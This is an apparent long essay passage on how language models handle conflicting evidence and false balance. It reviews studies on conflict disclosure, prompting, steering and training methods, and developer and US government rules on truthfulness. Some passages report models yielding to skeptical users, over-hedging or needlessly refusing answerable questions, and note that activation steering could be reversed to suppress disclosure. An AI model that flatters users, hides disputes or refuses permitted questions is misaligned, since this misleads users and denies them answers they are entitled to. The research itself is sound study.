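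In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether false balance misleads readers. In one experiment, 393 participants learned how a panel of leading economists had responded to a statement. One such statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 93% of the economists agreed while 2% disagreed. All participants saw the percentages, but some also read one comment from each side.

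When the economists strongly agreed on a statement, participants who read the comments perceived less agreement and were less likely to think there was enough to guide policy. On statements that divided the economists, the comments made little difference. Seeing exact figures therefore didn't fully offset the effect of reading two opposing comments.

Other evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. Koehler describes experiments in which readers of "balanced" articles about vaccines and autism overestimated the disagreement among experts, though two further studies on other topics had mixed results. Northwestern University (2022) also reported that two-sided coverage can lead audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. In an experiment described in Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*, a statement emphasizing the consensus among experts reduced the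 weight that readers gave to climate change deniers. A model should therefore state which side most experts take and avoid pairing one quotation from each side.

Wikipedia addresses false balance with a rule called due weight. Editors should cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and may leave out the views of tiny minorities. The article on the Earth, for example, doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Applying this rule to short answers often means omitting minority views. About 97% of climate experts accept that humans are causing global warming, so a strictly proportional 100-word answer would have three words about other views.

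Due weight is better than counting documents, because it leaves out unreliable sources. But it measures prominence rather than truth. If the explorer's seventy copies appear in respectable reference works, they could easily outweigh the three records. Wikipedia also discourages editors from drawing their own conclusions from original records, so its article might well give 1871 until a historian publishes the case for 1873. That caution makes sense for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, but a model that can examine the records has less reason to wait.

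### Do models retreat when users doubt the science?

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so a user who expresses doubt might push a model into false balance. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested this by asking three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's remarks from neutral to strongly skeptical.

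When users expressed strong doubt about climate change, none of the models shifted to false balance. Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and rated the reply to the skeptic as firmer in 64% of the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B also asserted the consensus more, but in a softer tone. Mistral-7B's answers hardly changed.

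Cheon doubts that all of this steadiness is dependable. A classifier trained on the models' internal states perfectly distinguished neutral from strongly skeptical prompts in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral's answers may have stayed the same because its internal states barely reflected the user's doubt.

The result also varied with the subject and the length of the conversation. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker when the user was skeptical. Over five turns of growing pressure about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly, and Qwen's answers weakened the most overall. The main measure, a count of certain kinds of phrases, is a rough guide to what an answer conveys, and the models are much smaller than today's leading assistants. The study is evidence that models don't generally weaken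 their claims in single replies to skeptical users, but it doesn't show that they avoid doing so in long conversations.

### Committing too early

A model that always sides with the consensus will sometimes be wrong. In a preliminary report in 1921, the American zoologist Theophilus Painter hesitated between 46 chromosomes in human cells, the correct number, and 48, because the chromosomes were crowded together and hard to count. In 1923 he reported 48. Other researchers got the same count, and textbooks repeated it for three decades.

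In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, working in Sweden with better methods, published the correct number of human chromosomes, 46. They mentioned colleagues who had repeatedly counted 46 in human liver cells and had suspended their study because they couldn't find the expected 48.

A language model in 1950 would have said that humans have 48 chromosomes, and so would an editor who followed due weight. An instruction to report disputes wouldn't have helped much, because hardly anyone had published a different number. A more useful answer would have included how scientists got the number: "48, based on microscope counts of chromosomes that are hard to tell apart." Giving only the number makes a consensus harder to correct, whereas including the basis would have given a researcher who kept counting 46 some reason to trust the slides over the textbook.

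The campaign against false balance may have done similar harm. In the opinion piece *Climate Journalism is Broken*, Pielke argues that the "balance as bias" thesis drove legitimate differences of opinion out of climate reporting and let advocacy spread unchecked. This complaint is no reason to doubt that humans are warming the planet, but scientists who agree on that can still disagree about how much warming contributed to a particular heatwave. A model that rightly states human-caused warming as fact can easily give a single answer about the heatwave before the evidence supports one.

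How likely does an error have to be before a model should mention it? One way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of a warning with the cost of reading it. The warning is worthwhile if

chance of error × chance that the warning prevents the harm × size of the harm > cost of reading the warning

Suppose a warning would prevent the harm from a wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the model is 80% confident, the expected benefit of the warning is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5% of the harm. If it is 99.9% confident, the benefit is 0.025% of the harm, so the harm would have to be 200 times as large to justify the same warning.

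How much harm an answer does depends on how people will use it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) consider the stakes high when content reaches a particular audience through an official or professional channel, because readers will treat it as vetted. By that standard, a doubtful dose deserves a warning in a hospital leaflet, even if the same doubt would be trivial in someone's private notes.

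### An answer that does both

A model can usually both name an answer and report the dispute. It can start with the better-supported answer, say roughly how likely it is to be right, and then explain who disagrees and why.

Luo and colleagues propose further requirements for when a user's document contradicts what the model has learned. The model should point out the conflict, correct the false claim instead of repeating it, and make clear which information comes from the document and which from its own knowledge. The reader should also be able to check the claim independently. For the birth year, the model should name or link to the encyclopedia and the records.

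| Question | Combined answer |
|---|---|
| When was the explorer born? | "Probably 1873 (about 80%). Three independent records give that year. Most reference works say 1871, but they all copy one encyclopedia." |
| How does MTHFR 677TT affect the risk of colorectal cancer? | "It probably goes with a lower risk (about 70%). A meta-analysis found this. Other studies found a higher risk, and their abstracts don't explain the difference." |
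| Do vaccines cause autism? | "No. Large studies have found no link. The idea became popular after a 1998 paper that the journal later retracted." |

The birth-year answer starts with the most probable year, so even a reader who stops after two words sees it. It also explains why the majority is probably wrong, which "80%" alone would not.

The 70% in the medical answer is only an example of what a model might conclude if it gave the meta-analysis the most weight. According to the answer's last sentence, nobody has explained the contradiction. A model that finds an explanation, such as a difference in diet between the groups studied, should include it so that readers can see which finding applies to them. The medical answer could pass the biomedical benchmark's test for a justified choice, which allows a preferred conclusion with some uncertainty, but it would probably fail as a neutral summary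 in CONFLICTS.

The vaccine answer has no percentage because even "99%" might suggest real doubt. It explains where the dissent came from without presenting it as a second side. If the user asked what the dissenters believe, the model could describe their arguments at length and say what is wrong with them. When a question is settled and few people have heard of the dissenters, the model can leave them out.

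When people disagree about values, there may be no better-supported answer to put first. A model asked whether people ought to donate blood can report how donation affects patients and donors, then set out the main moral views without giving any of them a probability.

### What the combined answer costs

The birth-year answer takes 21 words, while "1873" takes one, but most facts aren't contested and need only the short answer. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions for 3.3% of the Wikipedia facts they sampled. At that rate, a biography with thirty dates would need about one longer answer, adding about 20 words. Treating all thirty dates this way would add about 600. The true rate is probably higher, but the extra length would still be modest.

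Research questions need longer answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed about 220 words for a conclusion with its sources, reasons and limitations, which is a lot to read on a phone and even more to listen to from a voice assistant. A model could give the verdict and the main reason first and offer the rest on request. Many users might not ask for the rest, so the first sentence has to include the word "probably".

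Longer answers can also be less clear. Models that tried both to commit to one answer and to acknowledge the opposing evidence sometimes contradicted themselves, and Koehler's experiment suggests that readers may take a dispute more seriously than the figures justify. A reader of the combined answer about the explorer might be left less than 80% sure of 1873. Nobody has measured this effect for the birth-year answer, and it probably depends on how much space the answer gives to 1871.

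Some formats, such as the date field in a database, have room for only one value. The model should then enter 1873 and record the dispute in a notes field if the database has one.

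## Do current models disclose disagreement, and can they be taught to?

A model has to mention a conflict before it can explain that 1873 is probably right and that most reference works give a different answer. Conflicts are common. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which searches turned up contradictory evidence for 25% of questions, and *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites another in which they did so for 57%. Models leave many of these conflicts out of their answers, but the evidence for this comes from models that are small or more than a year old.

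### How often do models mention a conflict?

*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan et al., 2025) tested eight leading models of the time on NatConfQA, a set of questions built from fact-checks of claims about climate and health. Each question comes with several passages, and for 269 questions the passages give conflicting answers. For example, one passage might put the warming caused by greenhouse gases at 0.45°C and another at 0.8°C. The researchers asked the models to answer from the passages and measured conflict recall, the share of conflicting pairs of answers that a response presented as conflicting. Conflict recall ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 68% for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

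A reviewer sorted 80 faulty responses from four of the models. In 42% of them, the model gave only one answer. In 17%, it merged the answers into something vaguer. For the explorer, this might be "born in the early 1870s", which is true but hides the dispute. In 13%, the model invented information to reconcile the answers.

Very small models disclose much less. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 0.8 billion parameters, questions with two documents that supported incompatible answers. Without an instruction to report disagreement, the model mentioned the conflict in 10.9% of its responses. Yet a simple measurement of its internal state as it wrote its answer identified almost perfectly which document it was following. A related signal was stronger when the documents conflicted than when they agreed, so the conflict may have affected the model even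 when its response didn't mention it.

ConflictScore measures how many of a response's claims leave out contrary evidence. An AI model splits the response into single claims and checks each one against every document. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. For example, "Everyone should get vaccinated" is conflicted if some documents support it and others list exceptions. A version that includes the exceptions is not conflicted, because a document that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports from conflicting web pages on 100 controversial subjects. On average, 51% to 54% of the claims in a report were conflicted.

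This figure probably overstates how often the models failed to disclose a dispute. Suppose a report reads, "The encyclopedia gives 1871. Three records give 1873." The scoring system can treat these as two claims, each contradicted by a document, so a clear account of the dispute can get a bad score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The measure also weights all documents equally, so a single unreliable page can cause a well-established claim to be counted as conflicted.

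### Disputes that exist only in the training text

All three tests put the conflicting documents in the prompt. They show how a model handles a dispute it can read there, but not whether it can report a dispute that appears only in its training text. A model may retain the answers from training without retaining who gave them.

Few researchers have studied conflicts within a model's memory. Pham and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of conflicting biographies, knew of only two notable earlier studies. One found that models were less certain about disputable facts than about settled ones.

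*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes semantic entropy, a way to measure such conflicts. Researchers ask a model the same question many times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. A model that answers 1871 in 70% of runs and 1873 in 30% has an entropy of 0.61, while one that always answers 1871 has an entropy of zero, whether or not the year is disputed. But a model trained on nothing about the subject could also score 0.61 by guessing between the two years, so varied answers don't distinguish a dispute from ignorance.

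The same paper reports that misleading documents changed models' answers about fixed facts more easily than those about facts that change or are in dispute. Results from experiments that supply documents to models may therefore not apply to facts that were already contested in the training text.

A direct test would be to train a model on a known mixture of documents, then ask it whether sources disagree without showing it any of them. Pham and colleagues' biographies would suit this test, but their experiments measured which answer a model favored, not whether it could report the conflict. An assistant that searches the web can sometimes avoid relying on memory, provided the search finds both answers.

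### How to tell better judgement from more hedging

A remedy can make a model mention more conflicts just by making it more cautious about everything. Training can cause this general caution unintentionally. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on an AI judge's preferences. On one benchmark, the share of responses with a hedge such as "appears to be" rose from 11% to 55%. On another it rose from 77% to 100%, so readers could not use the presence of a hedge to tell which answers were less certain.

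To separate judgement from caution, an evaluator needs two rates: how often the model reports a conflict when there is one (the hit rate), and how often it reports one when there isn't (the false-alarm rate). Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines them into a measure of discrimination:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that reports conflicts at random has a *d*′ of zero, however often it reports them. The numbers below are invented.

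| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| After a remedy that improves judgement | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| After a remedy that only increases hedging | 80% | 21% | 1.6 |

In the last row, the model reports many more real conflicts but is no better at recognizing them. The two remedies would look equally good if we measured only the hit rate.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a test suite that covers both controversial and settled topics. The suite counts hedging words, and a well-calibrated model should hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time. Testing both kinds of topic is right, but counting hedging words is a crude measure of whether a model discloses a dispute. The count would miss "One source gives 1871 and another gives 1873", which reports a dispute, and include "he was perhaps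 born in 1871", which doesn't mention one.

### Asking the model to look for conflicts

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. When Nachshoni and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to identify and indicate any conflicts, recall rose for all eight models, by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The table shows four of the models. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that were actually in the passages.

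| Model | Recall, ordinary prompt | Recall, told to look | Precision, ordinary prompt | Precision, told to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 65% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 64% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 80% | 86% | 81% |
| o3 | 68% | 84% | 85% | 87% |

Precision fell much less than recall rose, so most of the newly reported conflicts were real. That suggests some improvement in judgement, but the gain was smallest on questions with a mixture of conflicting and compatible answers, where judgement mattered most. Average recall on these questions rose only from 46% to 53%, compared with a rise from 53% to 73% on open questions whose answers all conflicted.

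When four models answered questions whose passages contained no conflict, the instruction lowered the quality of their answers by up to 5.5 points. Nachshoni and colleagues measured whether these answers were complete and correct, but not how often the models reported a conflict that didn't exist.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Qwen3.5-0.8B mentioned the conflict in 35.3% of responses when asked to, up from 10.9%. On the CONFLICTS queries, naming the type of conflict first helped mainly when opinions or research findings disagreed. In Liu and colleagues' test, telling models to "be cautious and hedge accordingly" lowered the share of conflicted claims by only one or two points. Longer instructions, which also asked for the source of each claim, raised Qwen3-32B's share from 54% to 56%. The quirk in how ConflictScore treats attributed claims may explain that increase. Asking for specific conflicts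 may also work better than asking for caution.

### Giving the model feedback about conflicts

Liu and colleagues also used their measure as feedback. A model answers a question from ten search results, and the scoring system identifies claims that some results support and others contradict. The model then answers again using this information. The researchers tested the method on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question.

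| Model | Search results only | With an instruction to weigh the evidence | With conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Feedback added 0.8 to 2.2 points over the instruction alone. On questions where the system had found a conflict, Gemini changed 37 of its 50 wrong answers but only 5 of its 171 correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini was less selective, changing 16 of 43 wrong answers and 8 of 207 correct ones.

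This is evidence of better judgement about which answer is right, but it is little evidence about disclosure, because a multiple-choice answer can't mention a dispute. Feedback can also lead a model to adopt a mistaken majority view. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

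The method is slow because it checks every claim against every document. A response with twenty claims and ten documents needs 200 checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about six hours to detect conflicts in 2,293 test items, most of them much simpler than this example.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Assefa and Cho tried to make Qwen mention conflicts by altering its internal state. They recorded that state just before responses that disclosed a conflict and just before responses that didn't, and averaged each group. They then took the difference between the two averages and added a multiple of it to the model's state as it began new responses, a technique called steering.

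Steering was tested on 109 cases in which the model had ignored an instruction to describe the conflict and couldn't recall either answer without the documents. It made the model acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of these cases. Adding a second steering direction, intended to keep the model from settling on one side, raised this to 46 cases, or 42%.

In one example, the documents disagreed on whether the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 or 1989. The unsteered model answered 1989, which is wrong. The steered model gave both dates and said that the documents couldn't settle the matter. This is better, but a well-informed person would have answered 1996.

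Assefa and Cho steered the model only on contradictory documents, so they don't report a false-alarm rate. Steering strong enough to make the model disclose real conflicts might also make it report conflicts between documents that agree. This would be easy to check with the agreeing pairs they already used for other measurements. They also warn that someone could reverse the method to suppress disclosure. It may be safer to use the internal signal for monitoring, by flagging answers that don't mention a conflict when the signal shows that the model has chosen a side.

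### Training on reasoning about documents

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason about conflicting documents in three stages:

1. The model judges whether each document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and notes its key fact.
2. It decides which of Cattan and colleagues' five types of conflict the documents show.
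3. It writes an answer with citations, or declines to answer if the evidence is insufficient.

Training on only 862 original examples greatly improved the models' decisions about when to answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B with detailed instructions declined 63% of the questions its documents couldn't answer, but also 30% of the answerable questions drawn from the web. Afterward the figures were 96% and 3%. Counting correct refusals as hits and unnecessary ones as false alarms, *d*′ rose from 0.9 to 3.6, so the model became much better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Mistral-7B went from declining 24% of the unanswerable questions to declining all of them, but its unnecessary refusals on web questions also rose, from 2% to 8%.

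Some of this gain may come from the models learning to recognize a web address format, because the unanswerable questions in training and testing came from the same earlier collection, which had its own format. However, the answerable questions that the models wrongly declined tended to have fewer supporting documents, which suggests that the models were also responding to the evidence.

The gains in reporting disputes were much smaller than the gains in declining to answer. Mishra and colleagues scored whether responses followed the rule for each type of conflict, such as presenting both sides of a research debate or correcting misinformation. The score rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, for example from 0.74 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B with a short prompt. It fell from 0.81 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B with the detailed prompt. The AI judges agreed with human reviewers on only 74.5%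 of these decisions, so small changes mean little. Training also didn't consistently make the models more likely to adopt the correct answer as their own.

The reasoning stages seem to help. With a short prompt, 88% of Llama's refusals were correct when it was trained with reasoning, compared with 70% when it was trained on essentially the same examples without it. Reasoning makes the output longer, at about ten times as many characters for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but the trained models worked about as well with a 40-word prompt as with a 1,965-word one.

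### Rewarding answers that cover several views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded models directly for including more perspectives. They began with descriptions of social situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. During training, a model writes several responses to each situation. A second model compares the perspectives in each response with the references and allows each reference to match only once. The reward has three parts:

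- up to 1.5 points for coverage, the share of reference perspectives that the response includes
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, the share of its perspectives that are distinct from one another
- up to 0.2 points for format

Qwen2.5-3B scored 16.6 out of 100 for coverage when it wasn't asked for several views and 27.2 when it was. The trained version scored 46.7 without being asked, while GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 when explicitly asked. The trained model's advantage over prompting alone was smaller on a separate benchmark of social and political questions, where it scored 0.359 compared with 0.326. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 on that benchmark.

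Without the uniqueness reward, the model kept writing longer responses to increase its coverage. With it, response length leveled off and coverage was slightly higher.

This method teaches a model to present several views, but not when to do so. A response with one perspective can cover at most a fifth of the references, so the reward always favors giving more. That makes sense for disagreements about values, but a model that did the same when asked whether vaccines cause autism would produce false balance. Fu and colleagues didn't train or test the model on settled factual questions. Adding some, with a penalty for unsupported alternatives, would reward the model for telling the two kinds of question apart.

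### Keeping both answers

Pham Van and Tran study conflicts between a document in the prompt and what the model learned in training. In a well-known case from 2024, a search engine's AI answer advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on a joke from a forum.

A common response to such conflicts is to measure how much the document changes the model's predicted answer. This can reveal a conflict but not which side is right. In one of Pham Van and Tran's tests with wrong documents, the measure averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was correct and 0.367 when it wasn't. Such a measure might be enough for a system that only has to mention the conflict, but choosing an answer requires evidence about each source and an estimate of how often the documents are right.

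Their system works in four steps:

1. Before answering, the model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the document. It does this six times, and notes that recur get more support.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and assigns it a confidence.
3. The model reads the document and the notes, then writes what the document says, what it knows itself and how the two relate. Its answer includes both.
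4. If the task requires a single answer, a classifier estimates the probability of each candidate. The system gives the most probable one if it exceeds 50% and otherwise abstains.

The user states how often the documents are likely to be right, and the system adjusts the probability of any answer that comes from the document:

new odds = old odds × (odds for the stated trust ÷ odds for the trust assumed in training)

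The classifier was trained on the assumption that 25% of documents are right. Suppose it gives the document's answer a probability of 40%. That probability rises to 95% if the user expects 90% of documents to be right, and falls to 18% if the user expects 10%.

Pham Van and Tran's system got a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. With Llama-3.1-8B, it got 35.0, compared with 27.5. The notes were especially useful when the document was wrong and the model could answer correctly without it. Qwen gave the right answer in 67% of these cases, compared with 8% when it read the document in the ordinary way.

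The system did less well on unfamiliar material. On one outside test, the classifier's confidence averaged 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model was usually wrong, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for simply reading the document. The system takes five or six seconds per question.

The confidence attached to each note deliberately reflects how useful the note is as well as how likely it is to be true. A useful note with a 50% chance of being true gets a confidence of 67%, while a minor one with the same chance gets 20%. This helps the model decide which notes to use, but it would mislead a user who read the figures as probabilities.

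Pham Van and Tran tested the final choices, so their results show better judgement about which source to believe and when to abstain, but not whether the two-part answers report conflicts accurately. The system can also miss a conflict. If the model learned 1871 from the explorer's seventy copies and the document is another copy, the model's memory and the document both give 1871, so the system detects no conflict.

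### What a fair test would need

A test of disclosure should ask the same question with different sets of documents, so that only the evidence changes. Pham Van and Tran varied the evidence in this way to test which answer a system chose. For the explorer, a test of disclosure might use these sets:

| What the documents say | A good answer |
|---|---|
| Three independent records give 1873 and an encyclopedia gives 1871 | "Probably 1873, although an encyclopedia gives 1871" |
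| All of them give 1873 | "1873" |
| Twenty records give 1873 and one web page gives 1973, an obvious typing error | "1873" |
| Some give 1873 and others give March 1873 | "March 1873" |
| None gives a year | "The documents don't say" |

A model that only hedges more would do better on the first row and worse on the next three. The evaluator should check that a response names the two competing years, since "the date is uncertain" could mean either that sources disagree or that information is lacking. The scoring rule also needs to give separate credit for correctly disclosing a dispute, which Kalai and colleagues' rule doesn't do.

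Researchers could test memory by adding each set of documents to the training text of a separate copy of the same model, then asking every copy about the explorer with no documents in the prompt.

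## Who decides which answer is best supported?

To answer "probably 1873", a model has to treat the seventy copies as one source and the three records as fairly reliable. The people who set that standard of evidence are mostly the developer's staff and contractors, who choose the training documents, write the answer keys and grade the responses.

A model that commits to one answer passes its graders' judgment on to every user. If the graders reward the wrong birth year, everyone who asks that model gets the wrong year, whereas an encyclopedia editor's mistake may not reach readers of other encyclopedias. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public guide to how its models should behave, describes AI systems as interacting with hundreds of millions of users (OpenAI, 2025). If one in 10,000 of 200 million users asks about a disputed fact that the model gets wrong, 20,000 people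 read the same wrong answer.

The other two targets also require judgment. Matching the training text requires choosing the documents, and reporting the dispute requires deciding which disagreements to mention. But the objection applies mainly to naming one answer, because a user who reads only "1871", rather than both years, has no reason to look into the matter.

### Institutions that judge truth

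Evans and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge, and propose two kinds of institution. Adjudication bodies would evaluate particular statements when someone challenges them. Certification bodies would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful, before and after its release. Companies could set up these bodies, governments could create them by law, or the two could share the work.

The adjudicating bodies would look for negligent falsehoods, the errors that a system could have been expected to avoid. This standard depends on how much risk of error is acceptable. Suppose an adjudicator allows a flat statement to have at most a 5% chance of being false. If the evidence makes 1873 only 80% likely, a flat "1873" fails, even if the date later turns out to be right, while "probably 1873" passes. The standard therefore favors committing when the evidence is strong and adding a caveat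 when it isn't. It still requires an adjudicator to work out the 80%.

Evans and colleagues admit that nobody knows everything that is true, so any such body will make mistakes. They worry that these mistakes could become permanent in two ways. Political interests could capture the body and use it for propaganda or censorship. Or, without any bad intent, people could come to treat its rulings as settled truth and stop questioning them. They think early standards could last for decades, while AI systems come to produce a large share of meaningful communication.

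The human chromosome count shows how the second danger could arise. In 1950, an adjudicator relying on textbooks would have ruled that the true statement "humans have 46 chromosomes" was a negligent falsehood. If later adjudicators had treated that ruling as a precedent, a model that gave the correct number in 1956 might also have failed.

As safeguards, Evans and colleagues suggest that adjudicators shouldn't rely strongly on precedent and that the rules should target egregious untruths instead of making all systems agree. They also suggest that AI systems should be free to propose alternative theories, provided they stay truthful. A caveat lets a system do both. For example, "Textbooks give 48 human chromosomes, but some recent counts of liver cells give 46" would have been true in the early 1950s whichever number was right, and it would have told readers about the evidence against the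 consensus.

These safeguards work better against honest mistakes than against capture. A captured adjudicator can call any inconvenient statement egregious, and a rule against relying on precedent makes good rulings easier to overturn, as well as bad ones.

### What developers ask of their models

No independent body of this kind sets the rules for today's leading assistants. Developers write their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs.

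OpenAI's rules on disputed subjects date mostly from 2025. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes a ban on steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting important perspectives. A model asked about climate policy, for example, should give both economic and environmental arguments. By itself, this rule favors reporting the dispute. But under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the model should also make clear how much support each view has and avoid giving minority views undue weight. In its discussion of errors, OpenAI recommends expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves.

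OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026 in ways that could affect how models handle contested facts. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August revision clarified what a model should do when a question rests on a false or unsupported premise. For example, a truthful model asked why the Earth is flat has to commit to an answer the user didn't ask for.

The revision of October 29, 2026 was larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganized around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that follows this rule should commit to an answer it knows and otherwise disclose its doubt. OpenAI's summary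 of the other changes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), covers subjects such as memory, personalization and oversight but does not specifically address conflicting evidence or multiple viewpoints. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

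Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies. If a national archive gave 1871 because it relied on the encyclopedia, Claude should still answer "probably 1873". This protects users from an official mistake, but it leaves them dependent on Claude's judgment, which Anthropic trained.

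Under the constitution, Claude should also be even-handed, offering balanced information where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and speaking plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

### What the US government asks for

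The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies' spending, issued rules for the language models that agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, implements an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
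- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Without the word "reliable", a single web page claiming that the Earth is flat would oblige a model to express uncertainty about the Earth's shape. The word allows the model to ignore that page, but someone has to decide which sources are reliable. In the explorer's case, the encyclopedia is probably reliable enough in general for its disagreement with the records to count, so the model should mention it.

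The table shows which target each rule implies.

| Rule | Target it implies |
|---|---|
| Model Spec: don't steer users by leaving out important perspectives | Reporting the dispute |
| Model Spec: be truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about | Committing when confident, otherwise disclosing the doubt |
| Claude's constitution: follow the evidence, even against official bodies | The best-supported answer, with the right degree of confidence |
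| Claude's constitution: be even-handed where values differ or evidence is ambiguous | Reporting the dispute |
| M-26-04: be truthful and prioritize accuracy | The best-supported answer |
| M-26-04: acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information conflicts | Reporting the dispute |
| M-26-04: be ideologically neutral | Reporting the dispute on questions of value, and no clear target on questions of fact |

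None of these rules implies matching the corpus, which would hide the model's uncertainty from each user.

Vendors must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for more, including the standing instructions for how a model should respond when reliable information is contradictory. OMB suggests asking for scores that compare a model's honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which could help agencies distinguish a model that hedges only on real disputes from one that hedges on everything. Because these extra requests are optional, an agency can buy a model without learning how it handles contested facts.

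### How the Energy Department applied the memorandum

On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy told its contracting officers how to carry out the memorandum. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), covers contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. It leaves out management and operating contracts for now, partly because the policy is hard to apply to research.

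The letter's definition of truth-seeking repeats OMB's almost word for word, but drops "reliable" before "information". Under the letter's wording, models should acknowledge uncertainty wherever "information is incomplete or contradictory". Read literally, this would include contradictions between good sources and worthless ones. The omission may be accidental, and the letter elsewhere directs officials to follow OMB's original memorandum.

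The standard clause that contractors have to accept defines truth-seeking differently again, as aiming for factual, grounded and accurate outputs "with documented limitations". The contractor must warn users about subjects on which the system is less reliable, but the clause doesn't require individual answers to acknowledge conflicting evidence. A model could apparently answer "1873" without qualification if its user guide included a general warning that historical dates are sometimes unreliable, even though that warning wouldn't tell users that this particular date is disputed.

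The clause narrows OMB's suggestions in two other ways. It calls for tests on ambiguous and straightforward prompts, but only to check ideological neutrality, so the tests needn't measure whether a model becomes less confident when evidence conflicts. It also omits citing sources and comparing the outputs of several models, both of which OMB recommends. Its list of controls covers access, record-keeping and performance monitoring instead.

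The government decides whether a contractor has complied. If it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed, the contractor gets a period to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or seek to end the contract. Developers must also use test suites that the government defines or approves.

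A buyer is entitled to inspect what it pays for, and the word "reasonably" gives a contractor some grounds to object. Still, this arrangement is close to the one that worried Evans and colleagues, because the body that judges the answers is part of a government with political interests. The risk would extend beyond government users if a developer changed its public model to satisfy the contract instead of keeping a separate version for the government. The danger is somewhat limited because most of the department's remedies apply only to its own purchases, and OMB's memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

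### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

A truthful answer to the question "Are humans causing global warming?" starts with "Yes". Nearly all climate experts accept that they are, but Americans disagree about it, largely along party lines, which raises the question of whether that answer is neutral.

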